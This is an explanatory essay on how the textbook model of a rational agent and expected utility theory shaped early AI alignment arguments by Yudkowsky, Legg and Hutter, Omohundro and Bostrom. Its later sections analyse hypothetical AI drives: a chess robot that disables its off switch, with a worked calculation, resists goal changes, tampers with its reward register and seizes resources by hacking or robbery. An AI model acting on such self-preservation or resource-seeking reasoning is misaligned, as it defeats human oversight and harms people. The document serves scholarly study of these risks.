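# How the textbook model of a rational agent shaped early arguments about AI alignment

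## The textbook's definition of a rational agent

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses the action it can expect to be most successful by some standard. The idea is older than AI and comes mostly from economics and the theory of decision-making under uncertainty. Many students of AI first meet it in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the AI researcher Peter Norvig first published in 1995 and have since revised three times. The Gradient's podcast interview *Stuart Russell* calls the book "probably the most popular AI textbook in history".

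AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Many of the early arguments that this would be hard assumed an agent much like the textbook's, which has a fixed objective and chooses whatever serves it best. Writers from the 2000s onward concluded from this model that advanced AI would gather resources, resist shutdown, and do damage if its objective was badly specified. How much of this follows depends especially on whether the objective belongs to the agent or to the people who judge it. Russell and Norvig answered that question in their 1995 textbook, but their answer varies slightly between passages.

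### What the definition contains

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the book, start from a very thin notion of an agent: anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person qualifies, and so do a robot, a piece of software and even a clock. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, and disclaim any ambition to divide the world into agents and everything else. Four things then fix what is rational for an agent at a given moment:

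- the percept sequence e, which is everything the agent has perceived so far;
- the built-in knowledge K, which is what the agent knows about the environment from the start;
- the set A of actions that the agent is able to perform;
- the performance measure M, a criterion that gives a score to what happens.

For every possible percept sequence, an ideal rational agent does "whatever action is expected to maximize its performance measure", given that evidence and that knowledge. Russell and Norvig leave the definition in words. If h stands for one way in which the history of the environment might go, a formula for it is:

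best action after e = the a in A with the largest Σₕ P(h | e, K, a) × M(h)

For each history the action might lead to, the formula multiplies the history's score by its probability given e and K, then adds up the products. Russell and Norvig want M to cover the long run, such as an eight-hour shift or a lifetime, and over the long run the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Strictly speaking, then, the comparison is between complete mappings from percept sequences to actions, and the probabilities assume that the agent follows the best mapping after the action.

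The word "expected" distinguishes rationality from omniscience. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who sees no traffic, starts across the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet. The pedestrian acted rationally, because nothing in the percept sequence indicated that the door would fall and repelling it was not among the available actions. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though their percept sequence contains no truck, because looking was an available and very useful action.

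A choice between two routes shows how the parts work together. Route A takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 60 minutes with probability 0.1. Route B always takes 25 minutes. If the measure favors a shorter average travel time, A is better, since it averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes. With the same routes and probabilities, B is better if the measure gives one point for arriving within 30 minutes and nothing otherwise, since B's expected score is 1 and A's is 0.9.

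New evidence can also reverse the choice. If a radio report raises the chance of a jam on A to one half, A's average time rises to 40 minutes, and B is now better on either measure. Now suppose the chance of a jam is still one in ten, but the driver can find out for certain before setting off whether A is jammed. Taking B only when it is brings the average down from 24 minutes to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5 minutes. By the average-time measure, it is therefore rational to spend up to three and a half minutes finding out, for the same reason that it is rational to look before crossing a road.

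### A standard applied from outside

Russell and Norvig considered measuring an agent's performance by asking the agent how happy it was with it. They rejected this because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they fail to get something and then convince themselves they never wanted it. They insisted instead on an "objective performance measure imposed by some authority", the authority being "we as outside observers".

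All the agent programs in the textbook share a skeleton, which receives a percept, updates a memory, chooses an action and records the choice. The performance measure is "not part of the skeleton program" because observers apply it externally, and an agent can often do well without explicit knowledge of it. The book's example is the square-root function on a calculator. This choice is slightly unfortunate, because the printed program improves its guess until the square of the guess is within a tiny margin of the number typed in, and that stopping test is very nearly the performance measure itself. A printed table of square roots would have been a clearer example. A footnote extends the point to goals, which "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent" and merely describe how designers will judge it.

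The simulator code in the same chapter has this division built in. One procedure hands each agent its percepts, collects its actions and updates the environment. A scoring function, which the experimenter supplies, then looks at the state of the environment and adjusts the agent's score, and neither the function nor the score forms part of the agent's input. In the exercises on a vacuum-cleaning robot the measure is 100 points for each piece of dirt, minus 1 for each action, and minus 1,000 if the robot is away from its home square when it turns itself off. A robot that picks up three pieces of dirt in 20 actions scores 280 if it finishes at home and −720 if it does not, and it could earn either score without containing any representation of points. (Russell and Norvig were aware that a measure can be a bad one, and warned in a footnote of a cleaner that brings in dirt so as to have something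 to clean.)

The third edition (2009) gives an even simpler example in its chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*. A vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. It earns one point per clean square per time step, over 1,000 steps. Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Instructor's Manual*, prove that this program is rational by checking each case. If both squares start clean, it scores the maximum of 2,000. If only its own square is dirty, both are clean after one step and it scores 1,999; if only the other is dirty, it takes two steps and scores 1,998; if both are dirty, it takes three steps and scores 1,996. No agent could clean the squares faster in any of these cases.

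A program without goals, utilities or any forecast of the future can therefore be a perfectly rational agent under the definition. But if the performance measure deducts a point for every move, the same program is no longer rational, because it keeps moving back and forth between two clean squares. Whether a program is rational in this sense depends on its behaviour, its environment and someone's choice of measure, so it cannot be determined by inspecting the program alone.

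### Four designs, and the step inward

A table listing the right action for every percept sequence would satisfy the definition, but for chess alone it would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Designers need a more compact program, and Russell and Norvig describe four kinds, using an automated taxi as the running example.

A simple reflex agent follows condition–action rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, then brake." It works only when the current percept is enough to choose the right action. Older cars had no central brake light, so a single camera image might not show whether one was braking. A taxi following such a car has to compare the image with the previous one. The taxi therefore needs to be a reflex agent with internal state, which maintains a description of the world and updates it using knowledge of how the world changes by itself and how the taxi's own actions change it.

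Neither design has any information about the taxi's destination. At a junction the taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and the correct choice depends on where it is going. A goal-based agent therefore holds a description of desirable situations, such as being where the passenger wants to be, and works out which actions would lead to one. This agent needs more computation than one that follows a set of rules, but it adapts better. When it starts to rain, the agent can revise its estimate of how well the brakes work and change its driving to match. The designer of a reflex agent would have to rewrite many rules to get the same result.

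However, goals only sort situations into good and bad. Many routes reach the destination, and some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world (or each sequence of states). The agent uses these numbers to decide how much safety to trade for speed when the taxi cannot have both, and to weigh the importance of a goal against the chance of reaching it.

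This design puts something that looks very like the performance measure inside the program, though the 1995 wording obscures the change. Russell and Norvig write that goals distinguish only crudely between "happy" and "unhappy" states, whereas "a more general performance measure" should compare states by exactly how happy they would make the agent. Since "happy" does not sound very scientific, they add, the customary word is utility. They had rejected the agent's own happiness as a standard on page 32, but on page 44 they used it to introduce utility, linking the two with the term "performance measure". They seem to have expected some confusion, because the chapter's first exercise is to state the difference between a performance measure and a utility function.

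Lecturers have continued to set that exercise. The model answer in the National University of Singapore's *Solutions for Tutorial 1* is that an outside observer uses a performance measure to evaluate how successful an agent is, while the agent uses a utility function to evaluate how desirable states are. A simple reflex agent may have no explicit utility function. Doria (2024) set the question for students at the University of Mainz in *Exercise Sheet 1*.

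In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their textbook's third edition (2009), Russell and Norvig describe a utility function as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". An agent that maximizes its utility is rational by the external performance measure if its utility function agrees with that measure. The definition does not bring about this agreement, so the designer has to. Russell and Norvig also stress that having a utility function is "not the only way to be rational", and refer back to their example of the two-square vacuum cleaner.

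In one answer in the 2010 manual, Russell and Norvig define rational agents as those that maximize "their expected utility", and in another they equate rationality with optimizing a performance measure. Conflating the two is harmless for a student whose agent has the right utility function, because both descriptions pick out the same actions. It matters more for an argument that infers what a system is trying to achieve from the premise that it performs well. Such an argument holds only if the system actually has the utility function, or if there is some reason why its absence makes no difference.

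### The theorem behind the utility function

Russell and Norvig treated the utility function as more than just one of four designs because, as they wrote in 1995, "any rational agent can be described as possessing a utility function". They referred readers to chapter 16 for the proof. The result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are gambles that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Route A is a lottery, and so is route B, though it has only one possible outcome.

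The preferences must obey certain axioms. The lecture slides for that chapter, *Rational decisions*, use the names "orderability" and "substitutability" for the axioms most authors call completeness and independence.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never simply lacks a ranking.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
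- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between having Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order. If a 20-minute trip is better than a 25-minute trip, then a coin toss between the 20-minute trip and a breakdown is better than a coin toss between the 25-minute trip and a breakdown.

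Continuity is the least intuitive of these axioms. In *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) have their students plot whether an agent prefers Y or the gamble as p goes from 0 to 1. At 0 the gamble is certain to give Z, so the agent takes Y, and at 1 it is certain to give X, so the agent takes the gamble. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent at some p in between, which rules out an outcome so terrible that no odds could justify risking it.

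Here is a sketch of the proof for a finite number of outcomes. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any outcome X in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and U(X) is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, if a lottery yields outcomes Xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, replacing each outcome with its equivalent gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The result is a single gamble between the best and the worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is Σ pᵢU(Xᵢ), the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, it ranks all lotteries by their expected utility.

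In the example of the two roads, the best outcome is 20 minutes and the worst is 60, so route A is already a gamble of the required form, with a 0.9 chance of the best. The choice therefore depends on U(25), which can differ between two drivers who both satisfy all the axioms. If a driver counts every minute equally, U(25) is 35/40, or 0.875, which is less than 0.9, so the driver takes A. A driver who only wants to arrive within 30 minutes takes B, because a trip of 25 minutes is as good as one of 20 and U(25) is 1.

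The axioms evidently settle very little about what an agent prefers, since they require only that its choices among gambles be consistent. An agent that prefers dirty floors to clean ones can satisfy every axiom and still get the lowest possible score from the floor's owner.

This shows an ambiguity in the sentence about "any rational agent". In the definition, "rational" means maximizing the expected value of a measure that observers supply, while in the theorem it means having preferences that obey the axioms. If an agent is rational by the definition, M can serve as its utility function, since the agent acts as if it were maximizing M, and no theorem is needed to find one. The theorem is useful for an agent that has its own preferences and no stated measure, but it assumes those preferences and does not show that a given system has any. The two-square vacuum cleaner, for example, may have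 no preferences beyond those an observer might read into its movements.

The theorem also does not establish anything about mechanism. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig are careful to say only that a rational agent "must behave as if it possesses a utility function", a description that a lookup table could meet. They also give an engineering argument for making the function explicit, because one general-purpose algorithm can then choose the actions for any utility function. That is a good reason to build utility-based agents, but it does not show that a system built or trained in another way has a utility function inside it.

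In their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth leave readers to decide whether an agent ought to obey the axioms, but point out that anyone who rejects the consequences must give up at least one axiom. Completeness is perhaps the easiest to doubt, since an agent might have no settled ranking of a safer trip and a cheaper one. The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them will end up worse off by its own preferences, but that claim needs a separate argument.

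### Where the definition came from, and what else was on offer

Little of this originated with the textbook. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld brought in uncertainty and proposed maximizing the expected value of the outcome. In the eighteenth, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced external value, typically money, with an internal quantity he called utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later supplied the axioms. Within AI, Russell and Norvig credit Jon Doyle with proposing in 1983 that the design of rational agents is the core of the field, and Eric Horvitz and colleagues with suggesting in 1988 that the field rest on maximizing expected utility.

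Russell and Norvig also attribute the practice of describing an agent as a mapping from percepts to actions partly to behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who tried to reduce the psychology of organisms to stimulus and response. This mixed ancestry may explain a tension in the chapter, since economists start from a person's preferences while behaviourists avoid appealing to mental states. Russell and Norvig later called the general practice of building machines to optimize an objective that people supply in full the "standard model". By the 2020 edition, in the section *What Is AI?*, they thought it was "probably not the right model in the long run".

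There were alternatives in 1995, and the authors knew them well. Herbert Simon, an AI researcher who won the Nobel prize in economics, had argued since the 1950s that real decision makers lack the time and computing power to find the best option. In satisficing, his best-known proposal, the decision maker sets a threshold, called an aspiration level, then considers the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. A satisficing driver who wants an average of no more than 30 minutes will take route A or route B, whichever comes to mind first, since they average 24 and 25 minutes.

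The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the ideal that proposals for bounded rationality weaken or reject. This ideal includes complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve the resulting optimization problem. The 1995 definition does not require perfect foresight, as the cargo door example shows, but it sets no limit on how much computing an agent may have to do to find the best action.

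Russell already had a remedy for that. In a book of 1991, which Furcy (1999) summarizes, Russell and Eric Wefald proposed to redefine AI as the design of agents that act optimally given their limited computational resources. The name for this is bounded optimality, and Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains it as follows. A machine with finite speed and finite memory can run only a finite set of programs. One of these, or some small group of equals, does better than all the rest in the environments for which people intend the machine, and that is the program to aim for. If L is the set of programs the machine can run, the maximization moves from actions to programs:

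bounded optimal program = the l in L with the largest expected M when the machine runs l

The demand is weaker than perfect rationality. Some program always meets it, whereas there may be no real machine fast enough to play perfect chess. It is also closer to the 1995 definition than satisficing is, because observers still supply M and average over what might happen. The best program may or may not have a utility function of its own.

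## 2001 to 2008: expected utility enters the argument about future AI

Russell and Norvig left designers to decide whether to put a utility function inside a program. Between 2001 and 2008, some writers on future AI went further and proposed building or defining advanced AI around maximizing a single quantity. One argued that a sufficiently capable machine would end up with a utility function whatever its designers had done. That argument made a much stronger claim, and it included the early predictions about shutdown and resources.

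### One goal at the top

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a design for an AI that would stay benevolent even if it became far more intelligent than people. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the work. Yudkowsky assumed that any real-world AI would compare its picture of the world as it is with a picture of the world as desired, and choose actions that it predicts will lead from one to the other. He wrote that a mind could in theory pick whichever option came first alphabetically, but its actions would then tend to cancel out, and if it could modify itself it would soon destroy itself. He added that if alphabetical choice somehow produced stable, friendly behaviour, it would be "an excellent and entirely acceptable decision system".

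In this design a supergoal has value in itself, while a subgoal has value only because of what it leads to. The AI has one top-level supergoal, friendliness, which means roughly fulfilling people's requests and not inflicting on them anything they don't want. Everything else gets its desirability from predictions about what it will lead to. In Yudkowsky's example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E inherits a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the desirability of doing A later drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and E's desirability falls to 8.35, without anybody having to adjust E.

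Subgoals are only a way to save computation. With enough computing power, the AI could do without them and judge each action by its "expected supergoal fulfillment". This is the textbook's rule for choosing actions, except that the agent itself now holds the standard for judging them.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI should have only one supergoal, friendliness, and used self-improvement as an example. He thought it would be a mistake to make self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value than friendliness, even if programmers wanted a young AI to spend most of its effort on improving itself. In his view, the AI should improve itself because it predicted that a more capable friendly AI could do people more good. If that prediction turned out to be false, self-improvement would no longer be desirable. Friendliness would also not have to overrule competing goals, because a goal that did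 not serve it would have no desirability.

The same reasoning implies that such an AI would want to keep its goal. Yudkowsky expected a friendly AI to help its programmers build safeguards, since a hardware fault might turn it into something it would now consider unfriendly. Later writers used much the same inference to predict that machines would resist their programmers. Whether protecting a goal leads to cooperation or resistance depends on whether the programmers are content with the goal. Yudkowsky thought programmers would almost certainly make errors, and he spent much of the document on ways for the AI to correct those errors, including any in the supergoal itself.

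But *Creating Friendly AI* is a design proposal, so it gives little reason to expect that a machine built differently would have a single supergoal. Humans are intelligent without having one. Yudkowsky called the human goal system a "godawful mess" and could find no clear level at which to locate a person's supergoals.

### Intelligence as expected reward

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter pointed out that decision theory solves the problem of rational action only for an agent that knows the true probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies substitute probabilities, which are higher for patterns that a short computer program can generate. Hutter combined the two theories into an ideal agent, now known as AIXI, which no computer can run.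 He argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used this work to define intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for it is:

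Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
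- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (It has nothing to do with the K that stood for built-in knowledge in the textbook's definition.)
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a game of 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the game and nothing in the simple environment would score about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that earned 0.2 in the simple environment and nothing in the game would score 0.025, about 26 times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that just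 keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

The agent has to learn what its task is from the reward. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, and either of the other guesses earns 25. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will learn to guess differently. The agent always seeks reward, but whoever designs the environment can make the task a coin game, chess or anything else.

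AIXI has the highest possible Υ. It begins by giving every environment μ in E the weight 2^(−K(μ)), and after each observation it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation in that environment. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments by weight. This is essentially the textbook's definition of a rational agent, with total reward as the performance measure and a preference for simple explanations in place of built-in knowledge.

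That preference is open to objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The weights matter a lot, as the example with two environments shows. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that even the ranking of two agents can change with the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, but had no elegant way to remove it.

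Legg and Hutter also left limits on computing power out of their definition of intelligence, whereas bounded optimality, which Russell proposed in 1991, asks for the best program that a given machine can run. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their definition can therefore use an agent that nobody can build as its standard of perfection.

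Υ is a performance measure in the textbook's sense, since it depends only on what an agent does. Legg and Hutter were willing to count a gigantic look-up table as intelligent if it scored well. An agent with a very high score gets most of the available reward in most simple environments, so it must act much as a reward maximizer would. But the score does not show that the agent computes expected reward, as AIXI does, or that it would seek reward outside the environments in E.

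Legg and Hutter saw another difficulty in where the reward comes from. The physical universe does not provide rewards to particular agents. In humans the equivalent signal, such as the pain of touching something hot, arises inside the body. But a perfect agent with complete control of its own reward would keep it at the maximum, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interpreted the state of the environment, but for convenience they treated this system as part of the environment.

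### From any goal to a utility function

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro claimed that machines able to improve themselves would converge on an architecture derived from John von Neumann's work in microeconomics, and that they would show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. This was a prediction, not a proposed design or the definition of an ideal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a shorter statement of the case that became much better known, defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". It appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in early 2008, where Omohundro presented the argument in ten minutes. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is the easiest place to follow the argument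 step by step.

Omohundro began with a system that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it was built with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In Russell and Norvig's terms, this is a goal-based agent, and it has its own goal from the start. Their two-square vacuum cleaner is rational by their definition, but Omohundro's argument does not cover it because it has no goal of its own and makes no predictions.

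Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware. A better learning algorithm would benefit it for the rest of its existence, but accidentally altering its goal would do equally lasting harm. Omohundro therefore expected the system to study itself closely and then improve itself. He doubted that barriers would prevent this. If programmers denied it access to its own code, or gave it a sort of revulsion at changing itself, it could build another program to do the forbidden work.

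The argument for self-improvement does not depend on expected utility theory. It requires only that the system has enough foresight to predict what a modification would do, and a goal that lasts long enough for the benefits to count. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review, questions even this argument because many people reject high-powered careers and some do not want to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense. Those people are counterexamples to the claim that intelligent beings in general seek self-improvement, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about agents with one lasting goal, since most people do not have such a goal.

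The system would next make its goal explicit. Its programmers may have left the goal implicit in an algorithm. But the system can foresee that its future versions will also modify themselves, and they can serve its present goal only if that goal is clear to them. Foresight and a lasting goal are again enough for this step. The goal could be written as "win at chess" and would not have to be a utility function.

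Omohundro gave two reasons why the explicit goal would take the form of a utility function. The first was that realistic systems have conflicting aims. A robot meant to play both chess and checkers has to decide which to play now, and it can use a utility function to weigh them. Russell and Norvig had given the same reason for putting a utility function in their taxi. The reason is good, but a cruder rule, such as playing checkers only when nobody wants to play chess, would also settle the conflict. The second reason was that an agent without a utility function can be exploited.

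### What a circular preference costs

Omohundro used "exploitation" to mean that a system loses resources without any compensating benefit by its own values. His example is a person who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep driving in circles, wasting time and fuel without ever being better off.

Circular preferences become a money pump if other people can profit from them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, which leaves it with A again and $3 less.

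1. It prefers C to A, so it pays 1 and now has C.
2. It prefers B to C, so it pays 1 and now has B.
3. It prefers A to B, so it pays 1 and now has A.

The agent is back where it started and 3 poorer, although it welcomed every trade. After a hundred rounds it will have lost 300.

This is simple arithmetic and requires no theorem, but it only counts against circular preferences, which violate transitivity, one of the four axioms behind the utility function. A traveller who cannot rank a safer trip against a cheaper one, and who keeps whichever ticket he has when offered the other, has preferences that violate completeness. Yet he loses nothing in the three trades above, because he never agrees to the first. The argument does not bear on continuity or independence either.

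Omohundro used the expected utility theorem to get from "no circular preferences" to "maximizes expected utility". As he stated it, any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, using probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence), or it is vulnerable to exploitation. This combines the theorem with a separate claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The separate claim is that an agent that violates any one of the axioms can be made to lose. Showing this requires a different series of trades for each axiom, and whether it is true was disputed between 2017 and 2024. The move to expected utility is the only step in Omohundro's derivation that requires the full theorem, and *AI prediction case study 5* also identifies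 the move to a utility function as a key assumption.

Omohundro argued that the pressure to be rational would be greater on machines than on people. In a market, competitors look for irrational behaviour and take money from whoever displays it. Natural selection works similarly, but both remove only the weaknesses that some rival is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could examine its own structure and remove weaknesses that no one had yet exploited, provided the repair did not take too many resources. In the limit, it would become the rational agent of economics.

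The proviso about cost could matter. If nobody ever offers the agent the three trades, it may lose nothing by its circular preference, and the repair may not be worth making. It is also unclear what the repair should be. The agent could give up its preference for C over A and rank the options A, B, C, but it could equally well give up one of the other two and rank them B, C, A or C, A, B. Its existing preferences do not favor any of these rankings. Because every repair gives up a current preference, a system that wants above all to keep its present goals may be unable to both keep them and make them consistent.

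### Protecting the goal, and when not to

Omohundro next argued that a system would protect its utility function. Suppose a malicious arsonist tries to persuade a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent will refuse because it judges the change by its present goal, and the new goal would make it work against everything it values now. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied this argument to a fairly innocent request. A chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

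This argument applies to any goal that an agent holds and can foresee losing. It requires only that the agent evaluate future versions of itself by its present goal, not that it have a complete and consistent utility function. It fails for an agent with no present view about what it should want later.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be stored somewhere in the physical world:

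- The utility function might refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which the function stored inside it has the value zero, the best thing it can do is to replace the function. Omohundro thought this too obscure for anyone to want to build.
- Storage might be expensive. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent may gain by deleting parts that it does not expect to use.
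- Other agents might respond to the change. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested that an agent could add a taste for retribution to its utility function and let its rivals see it. Carrying out the threat would be costly, but if the rivals believe it, they will leave the agent alone.

The last of these may be the most important, since the same logic covers concessions as well as threats. In 2013, Omohundro suggested that a defeated military system would accept changes that preserved some of its goals if the alternative was destruction. He also suggested that a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to avoid imprisonment. Both are exceptions to the rule that agents protect their utility functions, but they follow from the same premise. Each agent accepts the change because the results score higher under its current utility function.

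He also expected a system to protect the accuracy of whatever it uses to measure its success. A chess robot will probably have a memory register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to maximize the number in the register, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number. If the function refers to games actually won, the robot gains nothing by changing the register. Legg and Hutter's ideal agent would have the same incentive as the first robot if it could get control of its reward signal. An agent that maximizes reward can therefore behave very differently from one that maximizes utility, even when both reward and utility are meant to represent winning at chess.

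### Survival and resources

The last two drives are to protect itself and to acquire resources. A chess robot cannot win games once it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. It also needs computers and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into machines and rob banks. Its utility function contains nothing that counts against hurting people. Omohundro compared the robot to a sociopath obsessed with chess, though he did not suppose that it would bear anyone ill will. He thought that almost any goal would produce the same behaviour, since space, time, matter and free energy are useful for nearly everything.

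The argument here also depends mainly on foresight and a lasting goal, although the goal must extend beyond the moment when someone might switch the machine off. A robot whose only goal is to win its current game has no reason to resist being switched off when the game is over. The pursuit of resources depends more on the kind of agent. An agent that looks for a good enough plan can stop when it finds one. A maximizer whose plan has a 99% chance of success still gains by raising it to 99.9%, and will use more resources to do so if it gives up little enough to get them. This open-ended pursuit of resources comes from maximization. A designer could build maximization in directly, so the conclusion does not require Omohundro's argument that all systems converge on maximization.

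A numerical example makes the argument about survival more precise. Suppose a robot expects to win 100 games if it stays on and none if someone switches it off now. There is a 10% chance that someone will. The robot can disable the switch, but the effort will cost it one win. If its utility is the number of games it wins, the expected utilities are:

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

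disable the switch: 100 − 1 = 99

The robot disables the switch. If the chance of shutdown is p, leaving the switch alone yields 100 × (1 − p), so disabling it is better whenever p is greater than 1%.

If the robot could disable the switch without giving up any wins, it would get 100 wins for certain instead of either 100 or none, so it could not do worse and might do better. Any agent that foresees this and wants more wins would disable the switch, whether or not it maximizes expected utility. If disabling the switch means giving up one win, the robot needs a decision rule to weigh that certain loss against a 10% risk of losing all 100. Maximizing expected utility is one such rule, and others can give a different answer.

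Even a robot that maximizes expected utility will not necessarily disable the switch. The calculation assumes that every win is worth the same. Suppose instead that the robot's utility is 1 if it wins all 100 games and 0 otherwise. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 0.9, and disabling it has an expected utility of 0, because the robot would win only 99 games. This robot satisfies the axioms, as does the one that values every win equally. In general, if 100 wins have a utility of 1 and no wins a utility of 0, the robot disables the switch only if 99 wins have a utility above 0.9. Most natural ways of valuing wins at chess meet this condition, but whether a robot meets it depends on its goal and does not follow from the theorem.

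Designers can also change the goal, which Omohundro allowed for with the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted". If they deduct 10 wins' worth of utility for disabling the switch, that option falls to 89 and the robot leaves the switch alone. But if the chance of shutdown rises from 10% to 12%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 88, and the robot disables it despite the deduction. The deduction also has no effect if the robot can get someone else to disable the switch and the designers forgot to penalize that. In 2013, Omohundro recommended giving machines cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and means of enforcement, much as human societies do with people.

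### Whom these writers credited

When Omohundro explained why machines would come to maximize expected utility, he credited the foundations of microeconomics, laid by von Neumann and then by the economist Robert Aumann and others in the early 1960s. He did not credit Russell and Norvig's textbook and had no reason to, since it took the theorem from the same source.

Yudkowsky listed works on evolutionary psychology and nanotechnology and a good deal of science fiction, but not Russell and Norvig's textbook or anything by von Neumann. The listed work closest to decision theory was a 1986 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how the framing of a choice affects it. He warned readers that the theory of AI behind his proposal was not "agent-based AI". Legg and Hutter credited their framework to reinforcement learning and noted that control theory had an equivalent. They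 did not list Russell and Norvig's book either, though they quoted a definition of an intelligent agent from a 1998 textbook by Poole, Mackworth and a co-author, and complained that most textbooks contained little about intelligence. Hutter's 60-page exposition of AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

The textbook could have influenced these works despite the missing citations, since people often absorb a standard textbook's vocabulary without thinking to cite it. But the works could also resemble the textbook without its influence, because economics and reinforcement learning already had agents that maximize an expected quantity. Omohundro added the prediction that a machine with some other design would turn itself into such an agent.

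## 2009 to 2014: the textbook takes up AI risk, and Bostrom restates the argument

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2009, cites Omohundro and Yudkowsky, who had made their arguments without crediting Russell and Norvig. It mentions both in the first chapter, in a remark about the need to guarantee that AI will be friendly, and discusses them at more length near the end. In 2012, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the case for convergent goals in a form that needs much less decision theory than Omohundro's.

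### Risk in the third edition

The textbook had raised the subject before. In the second edition (2003), the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* lists six ethical concerns about AI, the last of which is that its success "might mean the end of the human race". The third edition replaces a concern about privacy with one about undesirable uses of AI. It gives each of the first five concerns a paragraph or two, and spends three and a half pages on the end of the human race. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints long extracts from those pages, as does MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.)

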